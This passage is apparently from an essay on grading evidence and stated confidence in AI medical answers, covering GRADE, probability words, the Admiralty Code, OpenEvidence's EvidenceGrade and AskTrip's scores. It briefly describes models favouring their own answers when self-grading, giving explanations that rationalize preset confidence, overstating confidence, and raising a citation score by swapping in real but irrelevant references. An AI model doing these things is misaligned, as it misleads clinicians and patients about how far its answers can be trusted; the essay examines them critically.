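Those models are old, but a newer one was not clearly better. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small model that checks whether medical articles support the claims that cite them, and used it to estimate that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o but hallucinated at a similar rate. If the rate is the same, more claims will mean more unsupported claims in total. The model also flagged unsupported citations in recent clinical guidelines, and when the researchers checked 100 of these by hand, a significant proportion were real errors. Human authors make the same mistake, so an AI system's error rate should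 be compared with a careful expert's rather than with zero.

A system can badly misjudge the evidence for a claim even when every citation it gives supports that claim. For years, doctors thought that opening a blocked coronary artery was an obvious way to treat stable chest pain, until a large trial called COURAGE cast doubt on it. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* points out that a search soon after the trial would have found more papers for the procedure than against it. A system that graded by counting supporting passages would therefore have rated the procedure highly, even though the best evidence was now against it.

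### What can go wrong when a system grades itself

A system that grades its own answers may be lenient towards them. The reasoning that made a claim seem likely could also make the evidence for it seem good, and the system may favour text that resembles its own. To detect this, researchers could have two models grade both their own and each other's answers, then compare the grades with those of experts who did not know who wrote what. If each model overrated its own answers more than the other's, that would be evidence of self-preference. This conflict of interest arises easily, as it did in Jin and colleagues' project, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the claims for the training data and was also one of the three models that judged whether articles supported them. It matched the human consensus on 62 of 100 items, compared with 70 and 73 for the other two judges. It may have favoured its own claims,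 but it could equally have been a weaker model.

Asking more copies of the same model doesn't solve the problem, because they make many of the same errors. Taking the most common of three answers from Claude 2 did not make its risk-of-bias ratings match Cochrane's any more often. Damani and colleagues had one model write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the confidence scores from each. This improved the Brier score only modestly, since the scores were usually close together. A reader who saw five copies all answer "high" might mistake them for five independent opinions, as the analyst in the submarine example mistook the shopkeeper for a second witness.

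Different models should share fewer errors, but combining their verdicts can still help only a little. In Jin and colleagues' project, the combined verdicts of three judges were right on 74 of 100 items, one more than the best judge alone. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 76. With only 100 items, the gap between 74 and 76 could easily be chance, so this result doesn't establish how many errors the judges shared.

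A system's stated reasons for a grade may also have little to do with how it arrived at the grade. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites research that found that models compute their confidence while writing an answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal signals of accuracy are well calibrated but almost unrelated to their stated confidence. An explanation printed after the grade could therefore be a plausible rationalization of a number that already existed.

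Such stories can be convincing even when they are wrong. In Wang and Chen's study, GPT-4o-mini answered that antiplatelet drugs do not reduce deaths among people with narrowed leg arteries, saying that current evidence showed no significant reduction. The Cochrane review had found a significant reduction, with a relative risk of 0.76 and a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.98.

Having the model analyse its uncertainty before it states a number seems to help. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the specially trained model's calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03 on the trained task, and from 0.26 to 0.21 on others. The improvement suggests that the order matters, though it doesn't prove that the written analysis faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

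Users' preferences could also inflate grades. Researchers who study AI summaries argue in Stuff (2025) that training on human feedback may favour confident, broad conclusions, because people often prefer concise and assertive answers. If users also prefer answers with high grades, the same training would raise the grades. Summaries already overstate findings. According to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*, summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2 were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalised conclusions, and those by the newer ChatGPT-4o were nine times as likely. Systems told to stay faithful to the source were about twice as likely to generalise as those simply asked for a summary, so an instruction to grade honestly may not be enough to prevent inflated grades.

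### Other ways to check a claim

A developer could use a separate model to grade the answers. Damani and colleagues compared this with self-grading by training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. They ran the comparison for one model trained on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs and another trained on mathematics. The figures are calibration errors, so lower is better.

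| Source of the confidence | Factual questions | Other tasks | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, trained only for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| A separate grading model | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| The model itself, trained for calibration too | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The separate grader judged answers far better than an ordinary model judged its own, but a model trained to judge its own answers did about as well as the grader or better. On mathematics, though, the separate grader was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The grader and the model it graded started from the same base model, so the grader may have some of the same blind spots. A grader from another developer might do better.

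The separate model doesn't have to be large to check citations. Jin and colleagues tested models on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles, where each article supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Med-V1, with 3 billion parameters, was correct about 73% of the time, as were GPT-5 and other leading models. Some of the errors came from badly worded claims and doubtful labels in the test. Even so, a checker with this accuracy would make too many mistakes to be the only safeguard.

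A fixed rule is cheaper to run and easier to inspect. A program can confirm that a reference exists, or flag a sentence that omits "may" despite a low grade, an error Gumus found AI agents often made. But a rule checks only what its author thought to measure. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a step that verified and repaired citations raised one system's citation integrity score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer objected that the test only checked whether the replacement references existed, so a system could improve its score by replacing a fake paper with a real but irrelevant one.

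Human checks are slow, and one person's judgement is not very dependable. In a study by Jin and colleagues, three people with biomedical training rated 100 claim-abstract pairs on a five-point scale, then discussed their disagreements. Their first ratings matched the agreed answer on only 54, 57 and 69 pairs, although they had helped to decide that answer. Each of the three individual AI judges did better than at least two of these people. The main advantages of a human check are that people are likely to make different mistakes from the system that wrote the answer, and that they can read the full paper.

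A separate model can reduce how much people have to read. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), SourceCheckup agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Suppose 10 of 100 citations fail to support their claims, and a checker correctly judges 88% of both the good and the bad ones. It would flag about 9 of the bad citations and 11 of the good ones. A doctor who read those 20 sources instead of all 100 would find nearly all the errors. The missed error might well come from a passage that the checker and the original system misread in the same way.

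## How do readers respond to grades and stated confidence?

An accurate grade helps only if readers understand it and adjust how much they rely on the answer. Understanding is easiest to test with words for probability, because researchers can compare the number a reader infers with the one the writer meant. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people interpret a word such as "likely" fairly consistently, but one person may take it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. The review also cites studies in which the same person's interpretation changed with the context.

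### What number does "very likely" stand for?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the panel had in mind. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%.

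Some participants saw a numerical range beside each probability word, either the official range or a narrower one within it. The others saw only the words, though some of them could consult a table of definitions. Printing the range in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the panel's limit of 10%.

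Participants also interpreted "very likely" more narrowly when the range printed beside it was narrower. Those who saw a 5-point range gave ranges of their own that were about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range. A writer can therefore use the width of a range to show how firm an estimate is.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the IPCC's words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing numbers helped again, and according to Fordham University, where Budescu works, it doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words.

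Where the numbers appear matters a great deal. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, which use ODNI's scale. Each person saw the statements in one of four formats and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the reports' writers meant.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
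|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the width of the range that the reader's answer and the official range share, divided by the total span of the two. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%. They share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. Precise readers score poorly on this measure, since an answer of 10–15% would get only 33% despite being inside the official range. Readers' best estimates are a fairer test, and they show the same advantage for brackets.

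The link and the pop-up helped little because most people didn't use them. Only 47% of those with the link ever opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. An AI developer who explains grades on a linked page should expect many readers never to see the explanation.

People who saw the brackets could copy the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they believed the numbers or would make better decisions. Even with the range in front of them, 18% of their best estimates fell outside it.

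Redefining the words can also reduce misreadings. Budescu and his colleagues based new ranges for four of the panel's terms on how Americans use them. These ranges matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates, compared with 26% for the official ranges. But people tend to read extreme words as closer to the middle of the scale, so ranges based on ordinary usage may leave no word for a very small risk. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the extremes, which matters most in fields that deal with rare events.

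Organisations besides ODNI and NATO also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "very likely" as 90–95% at the European Food Safety Authority and 90–100% at the IPCC, while ODNI's range is 80–95%. An AI system that copied the phrase from all three would need to give the range each time for readers to know what the phrase meant.

A number can't remove every effect of wording. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. GRADE's wording for low certainty, such as "may reduce pain", also suggests a benefit. Changing it to "it is uncertain whether it reduces pain" might put readers off the treatment, even though the evidence and the grade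 would be the same.

### Does a low rating change what people decide?

A GRADE rating is harder to test than a probability word because it has no official number to compare with the reader's. Researchers can instead show people the same finding with and without a rating and compare their responses. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials of this kind, in which 2,140 Americans saw an infographic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People who read that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than those who saw no rating, and judged eye protection 0.19 standard deviations less effective.

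These effects are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw no label would trust the information more than one who saw "low". With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

It is reasonable to trust weak evidence less, but it is harder to judge whether readers were also right to change their view of how effective eye protection is. A low grade doesn't mean that the true effect is smaller than the estimate. Still, a reader who already doubted that eye protection does much would have good reason to keep doubting it if the evidence for it was weak.

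*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two parallel trials, in the United States and Norway. Participants were less likely to say they would wear glasses in a COVID-19 surge if they had read about the uncertainty of the benefit, whether it was expressed in GRADE's language, in plain language or as a margin of error. The researchers consider this logical, since people have less reason to act when the benefit is less certain. They also see it as a reason to communicate uncertainty well if the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

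A reader who takes "low certainty" to mean "don't bother" has mistaken a grade for the evidence for advice. Certainty is only one part of a decision, which also depends on what the reader could lose by acting. Someone who already owns glasses loses very little by wearing them, so even a doubtful benefit could be worth having.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In the Norwegian trial, showing a margin of error together with plain language made the information seem less trustworthy, but in the American trial the drop was much smaller and not statistically significant. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion stated in the title of their 2022 paper, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. Candid labels are working if they reduce trust only in weak findings, but a publisher should worry if they make people trust it less in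 general.

Schneider's participants and those in the parallel trials were adults reading about a public health measure. Doctors and guideline panels see GRADE ratings more often and know more about the treatments, so these effects may differ in size for them.

### What do people infer from an AI system's wording?

AI systems usually express confidence through the tone of their answers, so readers have to guess from the tone how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these guesses with the probabilities the models assigned internally, which readers couldn't see. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or to short trivia questions.

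In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a measure like the C index in the GRADE studies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and question type | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
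| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' own probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but readers received very little of it. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. That overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so someone used to a more accurate system would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

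In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal probability. Readers followed these words closely. The data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording affected readers' confidence as if it did not. People will therefore follow stated confidence even when it is undeserved, which is a serious risk with models that state high confidence whether or not they are right.

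Longer answers also raised readers' confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help readers spot errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability. They kept only the judgements where the two already matched, such as those where a reader had seen "not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The benefit could be larger than this estimate, because nobody in the experiment had used a system whose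 wording always matched, and people who did might learn to heed its warnings.

All three models are out of date, and readers now have more experience of AI. More accurate models would also make high confidence more justified. But newer models still explain wrong answers fluently, so readers probably still need a signal other than fluency to recognise those answers.

### Can a warning reduce reliance on wrong answers only?

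An ideal warning would make readers reject wrong answers and keep right ones, but real warnings are less accurate. If an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and readers reject 30, they reject at least 10 right answers.

| How readers choose the 30 answers to reject | Right answers they keep | Wrong answers they keep |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56 | 14 |
| By a judgement that scores 0.59, like the readers' own | 59 | 11 |
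| By a warning that scores 0.78, like GPT-4o's internal probability | 65 | 5 |

The best of these methods removes 15 of the 20 wrong answers, but readers also give up 15 right ones. This calculation treats each judgement as a choice between keeping and rejecting an answer. If rejecting an answer only means that a doctor checks a guideline, each of the 15 unnecessary rejections takes a few minutes. The harm is far greater if patients go without treatments that would have helped them.

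A warning is also of limited use to someone who has no other way to find the answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had little specialist knowledge, so doubting the model did not help them find the right answer.

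### Clinicians who ask outside their field

A doctor who asks an AI system about another specialty is better placed than these participants, but may still find the answer hard to check. Such questions are common, according to an analysis by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues (JAMA, October 2026), as reported in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The analysis covered about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field.

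The share was highest in emergency medicine, but this may be less worrying than it sounds, because emergency doctors treat heart attacks and strokes every week, and a classification by topic could count questions about them as cardiology or neurology. The researchers used a language model to classify the questions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Jena still considers physicians' frequent use of AI in areas where they lack specific expertise to be one of the two main findings.

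Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period. Physicians who graduated within the past ten years used the platform most relative to their numbers. Other AI tools are spreading too. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of respondents used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

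Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis, while most published tests of such AI tools cover diagnosis and exam questions. Doctors therefore rely on AI most for treatment questions, on which researchers have tested it less.

Three of the JAMA study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. The study counted questions and did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients, so these ties matter less than they would for a claim about accuracy.

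In an accompanying editorial, which Jeannot summarises, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn that a citation does not guarantee that the system interpreted the source correctly or that the finding applies to the patient. Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's citations were to recent, high-impact work, which may make them look especially convincing. Such references could raise trust as longer explanations do, even if readers never open them. Steyvers and colleagues varied only wording and length, so their experiments didn't test this.

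### Words, numbers, letters or reasons

The experiments support printing a probability word with its numerical range beside it. Adding a number to an evidence grade is harder. A developer could print "low (65%)", because 65% of low-certainty results in Djulbegovic and colleagues' study kept their direction and statistical significance after an update. But the figure for very low-certainty results was 75%, so readers would see a higher number beside the worse grade. They might also mistake 65% for the chance that the claim is true.

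Letters take up less space than words, but they work only if readers know what they stand for. Army captains who had the Admiralty Code's definitions in front of them still disagreed widely about what the codes meant. Fewer than half of Wintle and colleagues' participants opened a definition that was one click away, so a bare "B" or "C" beside an AI answer seems a poor choice for the public.

Giving reasons might help more than any of these, because a reader can check a statement such as "based on one small trial". Steyvers and colleagues' results on length are not clear evidence against adding reasons, because many of the explanations they tested argued for the answer. Some low-confidence explanations gave reasons for doubt, but always together with words such as "not sure", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of those words.

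None of these experiments compared one grade for a whole answer with a grade for each claim. Budescu's and Wintle's participants rated single statements, and Steyvers's rated answers to single questions. Medical answers often contain several claims, some better supported than others. If a system gave its whole answer about back pain a low grade because its claim about ibuprofen was weakly supported, readers would needlessly doubt its well-supported claim about paracetamol. Separate grades would avoid this, but people might stop reading the grades in an answer with 20 claims.

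A randomised trial could settle the question by showing people the same answer with no grades, one grade or a grade for each claim, and then asking whether they would act on a particular weak claim. If 50% would do so without grades, detecting a fall to 40% would require about 385 people in each group, by the formula for the optimal information size. The researchers should also ask about a well-supported claim, because otherwise a display that made people doubt everything equally would look like a success.

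## Which features of these systems carry over to AI answers?

In the summer of 2026, two AI products for clinicians introduced grades that borrow from GRADE. OpenEvidence began assigning a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. AskTrip, a question-answering tool from the clinical search engine Trip Database, began scoring the evidence and the answer separately. Neither product does what a GRADE panel does, and the differences help show which parts of the older systems suit AI answers.

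### Two designs from 2026

OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade on 10 July. The company claims the feature grades the evidence behind every answer in real time, including answers to the many questions that no formal review covers. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, described the steps in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores every paper it retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. The model weighs the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question.

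| Grade | What it means, according to OpenEvidence |
|---|---|
| A | The best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples, substitute outcomes, or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
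| D | Case reports, laboratory and animal research, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

An A doesn't mean the same as "high" under GRADE. Suppose a doctor asks whether a pesticide causes Parkinson's disease. Nobody could ethically run a trial, so a large cohort study may be the best achievable design and could earn an A. Under Core GRADE, the same study would start with a rating of "low".

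Neither the launch announcement nor Nadler's account includes figures on how often the letter grades match trained reviewers' ratings. OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point that clinicians will help to refine. *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post from the competing product iatroX, lists weaknesses that it says OpenEvidence acknowledges. A quick search may miss studies, especially unfavourable ones. The system may treat several papers on the same patients as independent, or count a meta-analysis and the trials inside it separately. iatroX has a motive to stress these problems, but any system that grades evidence in seconds would face them.

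AskTrip began in 2025 with a single score. *Understanding the strength of evidence in our clinical Q&A system* (Trip Database, 2025) explains that the score sorted an answer's references into categories, with guidelines from respected bodies at the top. In April 2026, Trip Database announced a replacement, the Answer Score, with two scales from 1 to 3. Evidence Strength depends on the type of study, consistency and directness, with deductions for poor methods. Answer Quality depends on whether the answer addresses the question, reports the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions.

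Trip Database illustrates the difference with the question of whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as petroleum jelly. The closest article AskTrip found covered a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so the evidence scored 1. The answer scored 3 because it explained the chemical difference correctly and stated that there was no direct comparison.

The company planned to release the score in early May, but released it on 25 June, by then called "Answer Confidence". Trip Database's *AskTrip turns one today* (2026) describes the upgrade that included it. Users can also open a page that shows how AskTrip reached its answer. The Trip blogger jrbtrip gives the example of a question on Aquablation, a water-jet treatment for an enlarged prostate. The searches returned 292 results, or 202 without duplicates. AskTrip prioritised 26 documents, extracted evidence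 from 10 and cited 8. It then gave both the evidence and the answer 3 out of 3.

| | Formal GRADE | EvidenceGrade | AskTrip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a rating | Each outcome of one question | The evidence behind an answer | The evidence behind an answer, and the answer itself |
| Levels | High to very low | A to D, or U | 1 to 3 on each scale |
| Studies considered | All those a systematic search finds | Those the system retrieves | Those the system retrieves and selects |
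| Certainty about what | An effect on one side of a threshold or within a range | No stated threshold | No stated threshold |

Trip Database has published mostly users' opinions from its testing. In its *AskTrip Phase Two testing* (2026), some testers liked having a summary of the evidence beside the answer, while others found the summary's terms unclear. Such comments help with design, but they can't show whether an answer deserves a rating of 3.

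Both products draw on medicine, but researchers have also used language models for a task close to the Admiralty Code's. *KGV* (2024) introduced a system that rates cyber threat reports by comparing them with reports from other kinds of sources, much as an intelligence officer arrives at the code's number. The paper found a significant lack of standard guidelines for such ratings. If different tools borrowed the code's labels, they would share a vocabulary, but they would also need something like Directive 203's numerical ranges. Otherwise, "probably true" could mean 60% in one tool and 90% in another.

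### Features worth copying

AskTrip's first score shows why an AI answer needs separate ratings for its sources and its claims. As jrbtrip acknowledges, an answer could draw on guidelines and systematic reviews and still be poor. People who check sources already make this distinction. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) lists reviewers' comments on web sources they had flagged. One reviewer described a politician as respected but wanted a better source because the politician's writings had no citations. Others rejected opinion pieces or asked for the original source.

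Separate ratings could fail as the Army's did, when officers gave most reports a B2. A model given a famous journal's name may rate the claim highly for that reason alone. A developer could check for this by counting how often each combination of ratings occurs. If 95 of 100 claims get the same level on both scales, the second scale adds almost no information. A better safeguard is to hide the source's name from whatever rates the claim.

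An AI answer also needs a "cannot be judged" category, perhaps more than an intelligence report does, because a language model can write fluently on a subject nobody has studied. EvidenceGrade has such a category, U, but AskTrip's scales do not, so the salicylic acid question got a 1, the same score that several bad trials might get. The two cases need different responses, because a doctor can read bad trials and decide whether their flaws matter.

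Even a U needs an explanation. After AskTrip struggled with three questions about sexual and reproductive rights, jrbtrip pointed out that "limited evidence" can mean a real lack of research, a gap in the database or a failed search. A user who knows which applies can decide whether to stop looking, try another database or reword the question.

AI systems could overuse U, as human analysts overuse F6 in open-source work. A developer could make a system look very accurate by having it grade only easy claims, so developers should publish the share of claims that get a U beside any accuracy figure. They should also expect many unimpressive grades. Trip Database found that nearly half of AskTrip's first 10,000 questions had only moderate or limited evidence.

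GRADE's practice of rating each outcome separately carries over to AI answers as a grade for each claim. Elsevier's research assistant LeapSpace already assesses claims one at a time. According to the company's *Research with confidence*, its Claim Radar feature searches for up to 40 relevant sources and shows how many support a claim, contradict it or give a mixed picture. This helps researchers find dissenting papers, but a count gives a trial of 20 people the same weight as one of 20,000. The GRADE domains would be a better basis for the grade, with the count as extra information.

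When each claim gets its own grade, the grade depends, as in GRADE, on the claim's wording and the threshold. A panel can settle both before it sees the results, but an AI system usually writes the claim after reading the evidence, so it can get a better grade by being vague. "This drug may help some people" is easy to support and nearly useless. The system could instead specify the population, the comparison and the size of effect when the user asks the question. It should also split "safe and effective" into two claims, because a trial large enough to show a benefit may be too small to detect a rare harm.

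Specific reasons for lowering a grade are easy to add, and easy to check if they state facts. AskTrip's page on Aquablation labels the evidence "consistent" and "adequate". A reader can check a statement like "one trial with 84 people" more easily than the word "adequate". Trip Database's *Quality and AskTrip* (2025) describes an answer that cited a study of non-human subjects without making that clear. If every record had to name the population studied, the omission would have been obvious.

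GRADE raters sometimes count one flaw twice, and they can choose deductions to fit a conclusion they have already reached. An AI system could do both, and it could produce a plausible reason for any grade. Software could at least catch the double counting by rejecting a second deduction that relies on the same fact as the first.

Keeping evidence separate from advice has proved difficult. In the late summer of 2026, a clinician asked AskTrip about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The answer described the evidence as limited and indirect, but a green box beside it was labelled "Good". jrbtrip reports that the clinician and a medical student at first took this as support for the treatment, although it referred to confidence in the cautious answer. On 9 September, Trip Database announced in *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) that it had removed the coloured overall score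 and now shows the two ratings separately.

EvidenceGrade's definition of an A includes current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations, which mixes evidence with advice. About half the strong recommendations in the Irish guidelines were based on weak evidence, and a system that treated strong recommendations as strong evidence could give all of those an A. It would be safer to grade the studies behind the guideline and report the panel's recommendation in a separate sentence.

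Using several raters carries over only in part, because copies of one model are not equivalent to several experts. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares six bodies that oversee intelligence or military activity. Its authors had three instances of a language model repeat their legal coding without seeing each other's work. The three agreed on 30 of 36 judgements, with a kappa of 0.82, but matched the authors' coding exactly only 53% of the time. Most of the differences were a single step, and the model was systematically stricter, so the comparison doesn't show whose coding was right. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) cautions that agreement between two model readings differs from agreement between human coders.

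The problem of graders making the same errors carries over to AI answers. A developer could reduce it by using models from different companies as graders and having people grade a random sample. When the graders disagree, the reader should see a range such as "low to moderate" instead of an average, so that the disagreement is visible.

### A reliability letter for a machine

The Admiralty Code's letter summarises a source's record. An AI system could have a record too, and in one respect it is easier to establish than a spy's, because testers can ask the system a thousand questions in an afternoon. But that record may no longer apply a month later if the developer has replaced the model, whereas a spy is still the same person. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* notes that continuous updates make it hard to compare or generalise from tests of the tool done at different times.

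A single letter grade would also hide large differences between tasks. In *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), five models answered 92 questions about lung cancer. GPT-5, since superseded, scored 0.72 out of 1 on factual recall but 0.45 on the hardest questions, where the evidence was sparse or conflicting. There were only seven of these, so the second score is rough. The other four models also did worst on them. If such a model earned a B for its factual answers, a doctor would be wrong to rely on it as much in a case that no guideline covers.

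Keeping a separate accuracy record for each subject takes a lot of data. If a system gets 90 of 100 drug-dose questions right, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. Covering ten subjects with the same precision would require 1,000 checked answers, and the developer would have to repeat the work after each major update. A large company could do this, but a harder problem is that test questions may not resemble real ones. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) concludes that a model's results on a structured test of threat knowledge provide no reliable evidence about its performance in real analytical work.

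So developers should drop the bare letter grade for a model. They could instead print a dated statement, such as "this version answered 93% of 400 drug-dose questions correctly in October". A letter grade makes more sense for publishers and databases, which change more slowly, though even there a good record is weak evidence about an individual article.

### Ten pages, one report

The Admiralty Code reserves its top credibility rating for reports confirmed by independent sources. Independence is hard to establish on the web, where pages copy one another and often don't name the original source. A system that counts pages can therefore count copies of a single report as independent confirmation.

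A simple formula shows how little the copies add. Suppose k pages are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation c. Averaging what they report is then as informative as averaging this many independent pages:

equivalent independent pages = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Ten pages with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, independent pages. A hundred would still count as fewer than 1.25. If the pages are exact copies, the correlation is 1 and any number of them counts as one.

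AskTrip solves part of this problem by removing duplicates when several searches return the same document. It doesn't detect when different documents describe the same study. The Aquablation answer relied on several systematic reviews and guidelines, which probably draw on many of the same trials. Their agreement shows that reviewers interpreted those trials similarly, but it adds little evidence beyond the trials themselves.

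In medicine, trials have registration numbers, so a program can recognise two papers about the same patients. In other fields, a system could trace origins by following links backwards, looking for identical phrases, or noticing that several pages repeat the same odd figure or mistake. When it can't trace a page's origin, it should record the number of origins as unknown, because counting each untraced page as an independent source would reward sites that hide where they got their information.

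### Questions that no trial could answer

GRADE starts randomised trials at its highest rating because confounding is the main threat to a claim that a treatment works. Confounding doesn't threaten a claim about what a court decided. According to jrbtrip, AskTrip's 30,000th question was about the outcome of *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, a British case on informed consent. A court's judgment doesn't fit any of the study types in EvidenceGrade's definitions. A system that had to pick one might class the judgment as expert opinion and give it a C, even though it is the best possible evidence of what the court decided.

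AskTrip has already made this kind of mistake. When a user asked for the difference between sexual rights and reproductive rights, it criticised its sources for lacking "exhaustive empirical validation" of the distinction. No experiment could validate a definition in the way a trial tests a drug. As jrbtrip notes, a definition needs clarity, attribution to whoever uses it and some account of where others disagree.

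Such questions are common even on a medical site. Of AskTrip's first 20,000 questions, 12.2% were mainly about matters such as staffing, education, ethics or policy. Answers to these questions were labelled "High" or "Good" 49.7% of the time, the same share as for all 20,000. The evidence may have been equally strong, but given what happened with the question about rights, the label may not reflect whether a source fits the question. jrbtrip could not tell which explanation was right, because the data included neither the answers nor the scoring rules.

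A general-purpose system would need different criteria for different kinds of claims, as in these examples.

| Claim | Good evidence | Reasons to lower the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A drug reduces pain | Randomised trials | GRADE's five reasons |
| A court ruled for the patient | The text of the judgment | The system read only a summary, or a higher court later reversed the decision |
| A minister knew of a plan in March | Documents from that month, from people in a position to know | All accounts depend on one witness, or the witness had a motive to lie |
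| A function sorts any list correctly | A formal proof, or tests on many inputs | The tests left out empty lists, or used another version of the software |

GRADE's practice of checking what could make a given kind of evidence misleading carries over to AI answers. Its four ratings (high, moderate, low and very low) can also be kept, provided that the system names the criteria it used. Otherwise a reader might assume that a "high" rating beside a claim about a court means that researchers had run clinical trials.

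### One answer, three claims

An invented example shows how these parts fit together. A traveller about to take a ferry asks an AI system about velorin, a made-up seasickness tablet. The system replies that velorin prevents seasickness in many people, makes only 2% of users drowsy, and is safe to take with alcohol.

The first claim rests on four randomised trials with 1,900 ferry passengers in total. Without the tablet, 40 in 100 passengers were sick. The relative risk with it was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.74), which means 14 fewer sick passengers per 100 (10 to 17). The trials were blinded, had consistent results and studied the relevant population. If a traveller would consider a reduction of 5 in 100 worthwhile, the whole interval is above that threshold, and the evidence is still rated high.

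The second claim cites nine health websites for its figure of 2%, but all nine took the figure from a single clinic's report, in which one of 50 patients felt drowsy. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 11%. The clinic also had no comparison group, so the journey may have made that patient tired.

The third claim cites nothing, and a search finds no study of velorin with alcohol.

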